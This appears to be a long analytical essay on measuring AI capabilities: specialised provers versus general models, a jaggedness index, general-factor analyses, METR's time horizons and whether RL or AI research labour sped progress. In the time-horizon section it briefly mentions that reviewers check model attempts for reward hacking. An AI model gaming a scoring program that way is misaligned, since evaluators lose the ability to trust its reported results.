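On the day of the 2024 announcement, someone on the Lean forum asked whether AlphaProof was ready for research mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, said no, and later explained that Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques. Within two years, similar systems had contributed to some research mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, Aristotle and AxiomProver, had written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Engineer News (2026) credits AlphaProof Nexus, DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof, with solving nine open Erdős problems and proving 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

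Contest results also improved. On the 2025 Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

The newer systems are also less purely specialised. Seed-Prover's developers trained the model itself to call tools, and Aristotle combines a search for formal proofs with reasoning in ordinary language. General models were catching up by then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of Gemini working entirely in ordinary language scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, compared with 28 for the specialised pair a year earlier.

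### A contest specialist and its general successor

OpenAI compared a specialised system with a later, more general one in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The specialised system, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, then added a hand-built procedure for choosing which answers to submit.

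IOI problems have subtasks that earn separate points. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and 256 random test inputs. A selection procedure then grouped programs that gave identical outputs on every input, ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the results of public tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

The general model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning than o1 and had no hand-built procedure for contests. OpenAI tested its models on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competition website that gives programmers chess-style ratings.

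| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, but only 134 of those came from the extra training. The other 407 came from choosing better among the programs the model wrote, and simply filtering out programs that failed the public tests accounted for 285 of them.

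At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, just short of the bronze-medal cut-off of 216.97 given in the official IOI statistics. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, it would have scored 362, enough for gold. The model's thousands of attempts therefore included programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system could not reliably identify them.

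OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, with the usual limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 396, above the gold cut-off of 359.71. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a second program that was slow but simple and comparing the two programs' outputs. These checks did part of what OpenAI's engineers had designed the selection procedure to do.

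### How much targeting was worth

The contest results for o1-ioi and o3 don't isolate the effect of targeted training. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version of o3 tested on the IOI problems had more recent training data. OpenAI did not publish how much of o3's training was on programming, so o3 may have been trained on more programming problems than o1-ioi. The results show that a contest-specific selection procedure lost its value within months, but they are weaker evidence about whether a developer with a fixed training budget should spend it on one domain.

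In both mathematics and programming, targeting brought a hard result forward only by months. Gemini passed the 2024 pair's score after a year, though on a different set of problems, and OpenAI published o3's results five months after o1-ioi competed. A lead of months is still substantial for someone trying to anticipate dangerous skills, and a specialised system's success may be a warning that general models will soon follow. Two cases are too few to estimate the usual delay. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Lemmata proposed the harder test of training a general reasoning model on Go to see whether it could match DeepMind's specialised AlphaGo, and bet on AlphaGo.

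### From specialised systems to general models

AlphaZero is the strongest example of a hard skill existing without the skills that accompany it in people. AlphaProof is a weaker example because it relied on Gemini to translate its training problems and guess answers, and on people to translate the contest problems. Its prover was also trained on a great deal of text before it proved anything. But it solved one of the hardest problems in the contest without learning to write a readable proof, and it remained weak at a kind of problem that a quarter of the contestants could solve.

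A general model might not develop the way these specialised systems did. AlphaZero had no other skills that training could improve. A general model has already been trained on most of the easier material before reinforcement learning begins, because it starts from broad pretraining, and practice in one domain often improves its performance in others. OpenAI's models improved at practical programming as they improved at contests. On a test of repairing real software, o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 gained another 8.6 and o3 another 22.8. OpenAI gave no score for o1-ioi on that test, so its results can't show whether the specialist's lead was limited to contests.

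A general model can benefit from a specialised prover such as AlphaProof without developing in the same way. It can call the prover as a tool, much as language models already use calculators for arithmetic. The combined system would then be able to prove hard theorems even if the general model's own ability to prove them had barely changed.

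## Measuring how uneven a model's skills are

A general model that can use a specialised theorem prover as a tool could have a very uneven, or jagged, skill profile. To measure how jagged it is, researchers have to choose a list of skills, put skills as different as theorem proving and clock reading on the same scale, and decide what an even profile would look like.

### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" and reported a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 creative tasks about launching a new product, consultants who used GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. The researchers designed another task to be too hard for GPT-4. It was a business case that required combining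 a spreadsheet with interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' (2026) summary of the paper, 84.5% of the unaided consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

The frontier separates tasks where AI helps people from tasks where it makes their work worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called it jagged because tasks that seem about equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. The term first described how well people work with AI, though most later writers apply it to a model's own skills. The experiment doesn't show how common such failures are, since the researchers picked the second task because GPT-4 would fail it.

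As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning takes computers relatively little computation, while low-level perception takes a great deal. Robots still fit this pattern. They complete only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. But a weak skill can become a strong one. In 2020 GPT-3 handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, and mathematics is now among its successors' strongest subjects.

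### The jaggedness index

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure how uneven a model's skills are. Their method starts with a list of skills, which could take three forms. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has a manageable ten to twenty headings, but a high score under one of them may be a poor guide to how well the model does useful work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue has about 14,000. A list based on what people use AI for would suit policymakers, but it would always lag behind the technology.

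The next step is to compare the model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − human average) / (standard deviation of human scores)

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Since a model can be thousands of times better than people at some tasks, the method clips z-scores to between −3 and 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. It is zero for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything.

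Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. AIME is a mathematics competition with 15 problems per exam, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids.

| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, problems solved | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
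| ARC-AGI-1, % solved | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 | −1.02 | 75 | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between their z-scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model's skills seem more even. The gap narrowed mainly because the z-score for puzzles rose by 1.49, while the one for mathematics rose by 0.30.

Part of this smoothing comes from the tests' maximum scores. A perfect AIME result gives a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score had almost no room to rise, however much better the model became at problems beyond AIME level. The index will tend to fall whenever a model's strongest skill reaches the top of its test and its other scores get closer to it.

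The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The AIME baseline comes from students good enough to enter the competition, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 baseline comes from a more ordinary group. If the mathematics baseline came from typical adults instead, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would be 2.01 and 1.26.

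### Adding a third task

Morris and colleagues offer the two tasks only to illustrate the method, and adding a third shows why the tasks shouldn't be treated as more than an illustration. Suppose the third task is reading analogue clocks, and that it is scored with ClockBench, on which people get about 90% right. The benchmark's first human baseline came from five people, too few for a reliable standard deviation, so assume a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Any model that reads fewer than about 60% of the clocks correctly then gets the minimum z-score of −3, and every model on the leaderboard in March 2026 was below that threshold. For comparison, the table also includes an invented third task at which both models are one standard deviation above people.

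| Tasks in the index | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME and ARC-AGI-1 | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |
| The same, plus a task with a z-score of 1 for both | 1.25 | 0.76 | −0.49 |
| The same, plus clock reading at −3 for both | 2.05 | 2.19 | +0.14 |

Gemini scored as more jagged when the list included clock reading. The cap would also hide either model's progress at clock reading until that model passed 60%.

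The best protection against this is to choose the list according to a principle before anyone sees the scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) offers one candidate, a Google DeepMind framework of cognitive faculties. According to Import AI (2026), the faculties include memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition, and people take the same tests as the models. Someone still has to choose the tests for each faculty, and a test of visual perception may or may not include clocks.

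Morris and colleagues suggest that RLVR may make models more jagged by pushing them towards specific goals. They suggest developers could check this by computing the index at several stages of training, which would be useful if the list of tasks stayed the same throughout. For safety, they would track the general floor as well as the spikes, because they think a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely.

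### Clocks, puzzles and floor plans

The best-known recent example of jaggedness comes from the AI Index, which compares Gemini's gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad with how well models read clocks. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench read about half the clocks correctly, but that model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the comparison involves two companies' models. A single model can be even more uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 scored up to 69.2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, and 8.9% on ClockBench.

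The models' errors were also larger than people's, with medians ranging from about one to three hours, compared with three minutes when people misread a clock. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues that fine-tuned models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar clock styles but not on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the hour and minute hands also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed, so the difficulty may lie in combining several visual cues.

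Many of these gaps have since narrowed or closed.

| Skill | Earlier score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks (ClockBench, best model) | 13.3% (September 2025) | 66.7% (September 2026) | 90.7% |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1, Gemini Pro models) | 41% (2.5 Pro) | 75% (3 Pro) | 64.2% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld, best model) | about 12% | 66.3% (early 2026) | about 72% |
| Drawing floor plans from photographs (Blueprint-Bench 2, best model) | – | 0.586 (October 2026) | 0.586 |

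*AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the latest clock score, for GPT-5.6 Sol Max, which cut the gap with people from 76 points to 24 in a year. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan, and Gemini 4 Carbon now matches people. So two of the four gaps have closed, and the gap in computer use was down to 6 points by early 2026. Other visual tests are harder to judge. Gemini 4 Carbon also leads Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of interpreting scientific images, with 64%, but there is no human score to show whether that is a weakness.

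These tests are a biased sample, because benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract attention, and developers then work to improve the results. Illingworth argues that the clock gap shrank because every clock face has a right answer and developers can generate as many labelled examples as they like. That fits Karpathy's account of where models are unusually strong. Progress on well-known gaps is therefore weak evidence that gaps without a benchmark are also narrowing.

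Some weaknesses are specific to one model or even one prompt. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four assistants could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0% right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. Letting the models think for longer raised Grok's score by 32.5 points and Gemini's by 21.4, but lowered GPT's slightly. Through the developer interface, Claude scored 98.6% with the full instructions and 50.1% with a shortened version, so testing with only the short version would have made a skill it had almost mastered look like a serious weakness.

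### One general factor

If models' skills were becoming more uneven, their scores on different tests might become less correlated. Researchers check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models. When that sum accounts for nearly all the variation, a model's overall level is enough to predict its rank on each test.

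Nearly all recent analyses find one dominant component. It accounted for 79.4% of the variation in Zhu's July 2026 data, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which included more tests of vision and computer use, found about half.

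Overall improvement in models over time explains only part of this pattern. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the leading factor still accounted for about 60% of the common variation, down from 74.5%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for a change over time and comes closest to supporting the idea that models' skills are becoming more uneven. On four older benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The timing fits the start of large-scale RLVR, but the last group contains only four models. By a rough calculation, completely unrelated scores from four models on four tests would be expected to give the first component about 60%, so the 64% is hardly distinguishable from noise. The newest models also scored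 close to full marks on some of these tests, which leaves little variation for any common factor to explain. Krakauer treats the result as provisional, and it is too weak to set against Zhu's much larger sample.

Models can have a strong general factor and still have very uneven skills, because factor analysis compares models with one another, while a skill profile compares each model with people. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on hard mathematics and 10%, 15% and 20% on clocks. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a single component explains all the variation. Yet each model may be far better than people at mathematics and far worse at clocks, and the gap between its two scores grows from 50 to 60 points across the three models. Factor analysis first subtracts the average score on each test, so a weakness that all the models share doesn't affect the result.

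The choice of tests can also hide weaknesses. Zhu's main analysis left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it, so the analysis could not have detected the visual weaknesses that make up most of the famous examples.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI's second component was small and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

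Epoch AI uses this to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so improving it raises all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once to satisfy customers. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence. The transfer experiments showed partial spillover, which suggests something in between.

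The difference matters to anyone who relies on precursor skills. In the deep world, a developer could hardly raise a dangerous skill without also raising the model's general level. In the contingent world, the correlations reflect what developers have chosen to work on so far, and a developer who concentrated on a single hard skill could break them. A general score would then give poor warning of a dangerous skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own domain.

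### From a profile to an order

A profile gives a model's skill levels on one date, whereas the order of two skills depends on when each crossed its threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average in both mathematics and grid puzzles, but those scores don't show which skill passed it first. The jaggedness index contains even less information because it doesn't show which skill is stronger. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores were swapped, making it very good at puzzles and poor at mathematics, its index would still be 1.50.

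A single profile sometimes shows the hard skill above its threshold and the precursor below, but this may not be a reversal. The model may have learned the precursor and lost it in later training, or the prompt may have hidden it, as the shortened instructions hid Claude's ability to read an eye chart.

Comparing profiles from different dates gives better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the human average in mathematics but not in grid puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed it in both, so mathematics came first. This isn't an order reversal in the strict sense, because solving grid puzzles is not a step in competition mathematics and nobody had named it as a precursor.

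## Time horizons in different domains and how fast they grow

Test scores from two dates can show that a model overtook people in mathematics before grid puzzles, but they are a poor guide to how fast either skill is growing. A score can't exceed 100%, and ten points on a mathematics exam are not comparable with ten points on a test of office software. A time horizon avoids both problems by expressing a model's skill as a length of human work. If a model succeeds half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its 50% time horizon for programming is one hour. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025. Because the unit is the same in every domain, time horizons can also be used to estimate how many months one skill lags behind another.

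### From timed attempts to a curve

Measuring a time horizon starts with timing people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person repairs a program in 20 minutes and another takes 80, the length is √(20 × 80), or 40 minutes. The model then makes six separate attempts at each task, which a program scores and reviewers check for reward hacking.

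Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The version that also covers multiple-choice tests is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and β is the slope, which measures how much length matters.

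On tasks that a model can't guess, c is zero, and p is one half when the task is as long as the horizon. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β. The average slope β on METR's software tasks is about 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is about 12 minutes. On a question with four options, c is 0.25, and the model would answer an hour-long question correctly 62.5% of the time.

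A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, which models usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success is about even across such tasks as a group, but it can be much higher or lower on any one of them. GPT-5's horizon on software tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, whereas a fit that treated the attempts as independent predicted about 60%.

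### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in July 2025, in most cases without rerunning the models. Where developers had published results for single tasks or groups of tasks, the researchers estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where only an overall score was available, they assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. They used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software because the time between failures is a natural measure for driving.

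| Domain | Benchmarks or data | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning | METR's tasks, contest programming, contest mathematics, graduate science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's published and user data | Separate method | About 0.6 doublings a year |
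| Video understanding | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | – |

Growth rates differed widely between domains. The time horizon for competition mathematics doubled about every three months, which is a sixteenfold increase in a year, while Tesla's self-driving horizon grew 1.5-fold in a year. These rates don't show uneven growth within one model, because Tesla's driving software is a separate system from the language models that take mathematics tests.

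Computer use is a better comparison, since the same language models do it. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen, and WebArena does the same for websites. Most people learn to click through a menu long before they can write software for an hour, but the models acquired these skills in the opposite order. Programming doesn't require using menus, however, because an agent can write code by typing commands. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubted that inaccurate clicking was the whole explanation, because WebArena agents can read a page's underlying structure and still had short horizons.

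The method did not work for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes, which means little. When METR counted only the parts of a video that a question was about, length still had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's success. A question about a long video may require no more steps than one about a short clip, whereas a longer software task usually has more steps, each of which can go wrong, as in the pⁿ calculation for a chain of n steps. METR excluded a benchmark when the slope was below 0.25 for more than half the models, because a horizon is then a poor measure of what a model can do.

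METR warned that any single benchmark's result is noisy. The OSWorld estimate relied on overall scores and an assumed slope. Nobody had timed contestants on each competition mathematics question, so the researchers assumed the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The sample of domains was also narrow, and the benchmarks tested almost none of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

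### Software up to November 2026

METR has updated the software estimates several times. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how many days the best models' horizon took to double.

| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
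| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row of the newer version reuses the old estimates for the earliest models. A doubling time of 196 days is a 3.6-fold increase each year, and 89 days is a 17-fold increase. Growth accelerated on both sets of tasks, but by how much depends on the tasks. The newer set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) used the data available in August 2025 to estimate that year's doubling time at about 135 days, and judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than in the past.

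By then the tasks were almost too short to measure the models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks were long enough for the model to fail. Even so, the result persuaded Cotra that a January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. From May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

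In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on work that needed judgment.

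### Errors in the human times

All of these horizons depend on how long people take to do the tasks, which METR often had to estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because it had no valid measured time. The problem is worst for the tasks that matter most for new models, those of eight hours or more. People had successfully completed only 5 of these 31 tasks under timed conditions.

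ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 320 minutes could be anything from about 2.3 to 12 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which suggest that a task is harder than the successful times imply, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR had left these failures out because many had causes that don't apply to models.

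The doubling time is more robust because it depends on ratios. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles and the growth between models stays the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, though the public data can't test this. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the published trend.

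Each doubling of a time horizon may also reflect a different amount of improvement. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again among tasks longer than 30 hours. If it does, horizons could rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability.

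### Whether computer use caught up

In the 2025 study, METR estimated that the time horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than in the other domains as of March of that year. A fiftyfold gap is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach software's March 2025 level in 22.6 months, around the end of January 2027. With a gap of 40 to 100 times, it would take 21 to 27 months. If software's horizon kept doubling at the same rate, computer use would still be 50 times behind.

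The best OSWorld score of early 2026, 66.3%, was close to human performance. But OSWorld's tasks are short, so a high score doesn't imply a long time horizon. With METR's slope of 0.6, that score corresponds to a horizon about 2.2 times the length of a typical task.

METR took task lengths from recorded demonstrations and divided them by people's success rate. If the typical adjusted length is 2.5 minutes, the best model's horizon for computer use was about 5.5 minutes in early 2026. In March 2025 it was about 1.2 minutes, one fiftieth of the hour that METR estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software. That is 2.2 doublings in roughly a year. Doubling every four months would have produced three, and a horizon of nearly 10 minutes. This rough calculation suggests somewhat slower growth than that, but a typical length of 4.4 minutes would match a four-month doubling time. The data are too coarse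 to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of five or six.

They do suggest that the gap between the computer-use and software horizons did not narrow, even though models had nearly matched people's OSWorld scores. Claude Opus 4.5's software horizon of 320 minutes, from late 2025, is about 58 times the estimated 5.5 minutes for computer use, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours is about 130 times that estimate.

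OSWorld can't show when the time horizon for computer use reaches an hour. If its typical tasks take 2.5 minutes, a model with a one-hour horizon should score about 94%, far above the human score. The few remaining failures may then have more to do with faulty tasks than with the model's skill. Checking the forecast for January 2027 would require a benchmark of much longer computer tasks, with people timed on each one.

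Newer work across domains raises doubts about time horizons as a measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that how long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of models' success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. If that holds up, much office work resembles video questions more than software in this respect, and a lag in months has no clear meaning there. As of mid-2026, METR's results page still relied on the 2025 study for other domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

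### Reinforcement learning and the speed-up since 2024

Software horizons began to grow faster around the time developers began large-scale RLVR. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in four measures of progress. Three had accelerated: METR's horizons, a mathematics index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best fit for each was one straight line for older models and another, for reasoning models, that started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

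The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under such tight limits. WeirdML also tests programming with checkable results, so training may speed up progress in one kind of programming without speeding it up in a closely related kind. The evidence is weak, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

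The timing doesn't prove that RL was the cause. In the same few months, developers also began letting models write long chains of reasoning and use much more computation per answer. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that developers had greatly increased the scale of RL without producing any very large jumps.

If RL did cause the speed-up, the speed-up may not last, because the early increases in RL required unusually little extra compute. Suppose a developer uses 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL. Ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the developer uses 50 units on each, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total compute. On this argument, doubling times should drift back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027.

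We can't tell whether this has begun from the continued exponential growth that Newsroom America reported in November 2026, because growth with a seven-month doubling time is also exponential.

A newer explanation is that AI models now do a substantial share of AI research. METR estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic have advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to RL having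 made progress easier and part to AI's research labour.

Both explanations can be right, since they apply best to different periods. RL fits the change in 2024, when models could do little research themselves, and AI research labour fits the further change since late 2025. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A speed-up from cheap increases in RL should fade as those increases become expensive, and it should be largest in the skills developers train. A speed-up from AI research labour could continue after that point, and could extend to any skill developers work on.

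The available benchmarks are badly suited to distinguishing these. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes performance on them easy to improve through RL. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. Skills that are hard to check are therefore mostly missing from the data, so the measured horizons probably overstate how fast skills grow in general. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company records that horizons on real research work are far shorter.

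The same bias limits what a tester can infer from a lag. The two-year estimate for computer use assumed that developers would keep improving it at the 2025 rate. Barber and Denain's interviewees were already describing practice environments built from copies of websites and office software. If a developer gave such tasks as much attention as programming has had, computer use could arrive well ahead of the forecast, and testers couldn't predict this from the past trend.

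## Mathematics from 2024 to 2026: the order in which skills arrived

Mathematics has the fullest record of what happens when developers focus heavily on one domain. Tests exist at almost every level, from school exercises to questions no person has answered, and general models have attempted all of them. The record shows whether models passed the easier levels first and which other skills fell behind.

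### From word problems to FrontierMath

The table gives the date by which a leading general model had scored at least 50% on each kind of problem. These are dates of published results, so models may have reached 50% on some kinds earlier.

| Problems | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems | Above 50% | By mid-2022 |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Above 50% | By mid-2022 |
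| AIME 2024 | 74% (o1) | September 2024 |
| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 83%, or 35 of 42 points (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | July 2025 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | March 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | About 88% (Claude Fable 5) | By June 2026 |
| Open research problems | Below 50% | – |

RLVR played no part in the results in the first two rows. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that AI systems still struggled with school word problems in 2021. Leading models passed 50% on both sets about two years before o1. The clearest link to RLVR is in the AIME row, where o1 made a large gain over GPT-4o.

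At the 2025 Olympiad, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind models each solved five of the six problems. Gemini Deep Think finished well within the contestants' time limit, according to Live Science, whereas DeepMind's specialised systems had needed days in 2024. Researchers quoted by Willison say that OpenAI's model used no tools. Both models missed a combinatorics problem about tiling, which was also the hardest problem for the contestants. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

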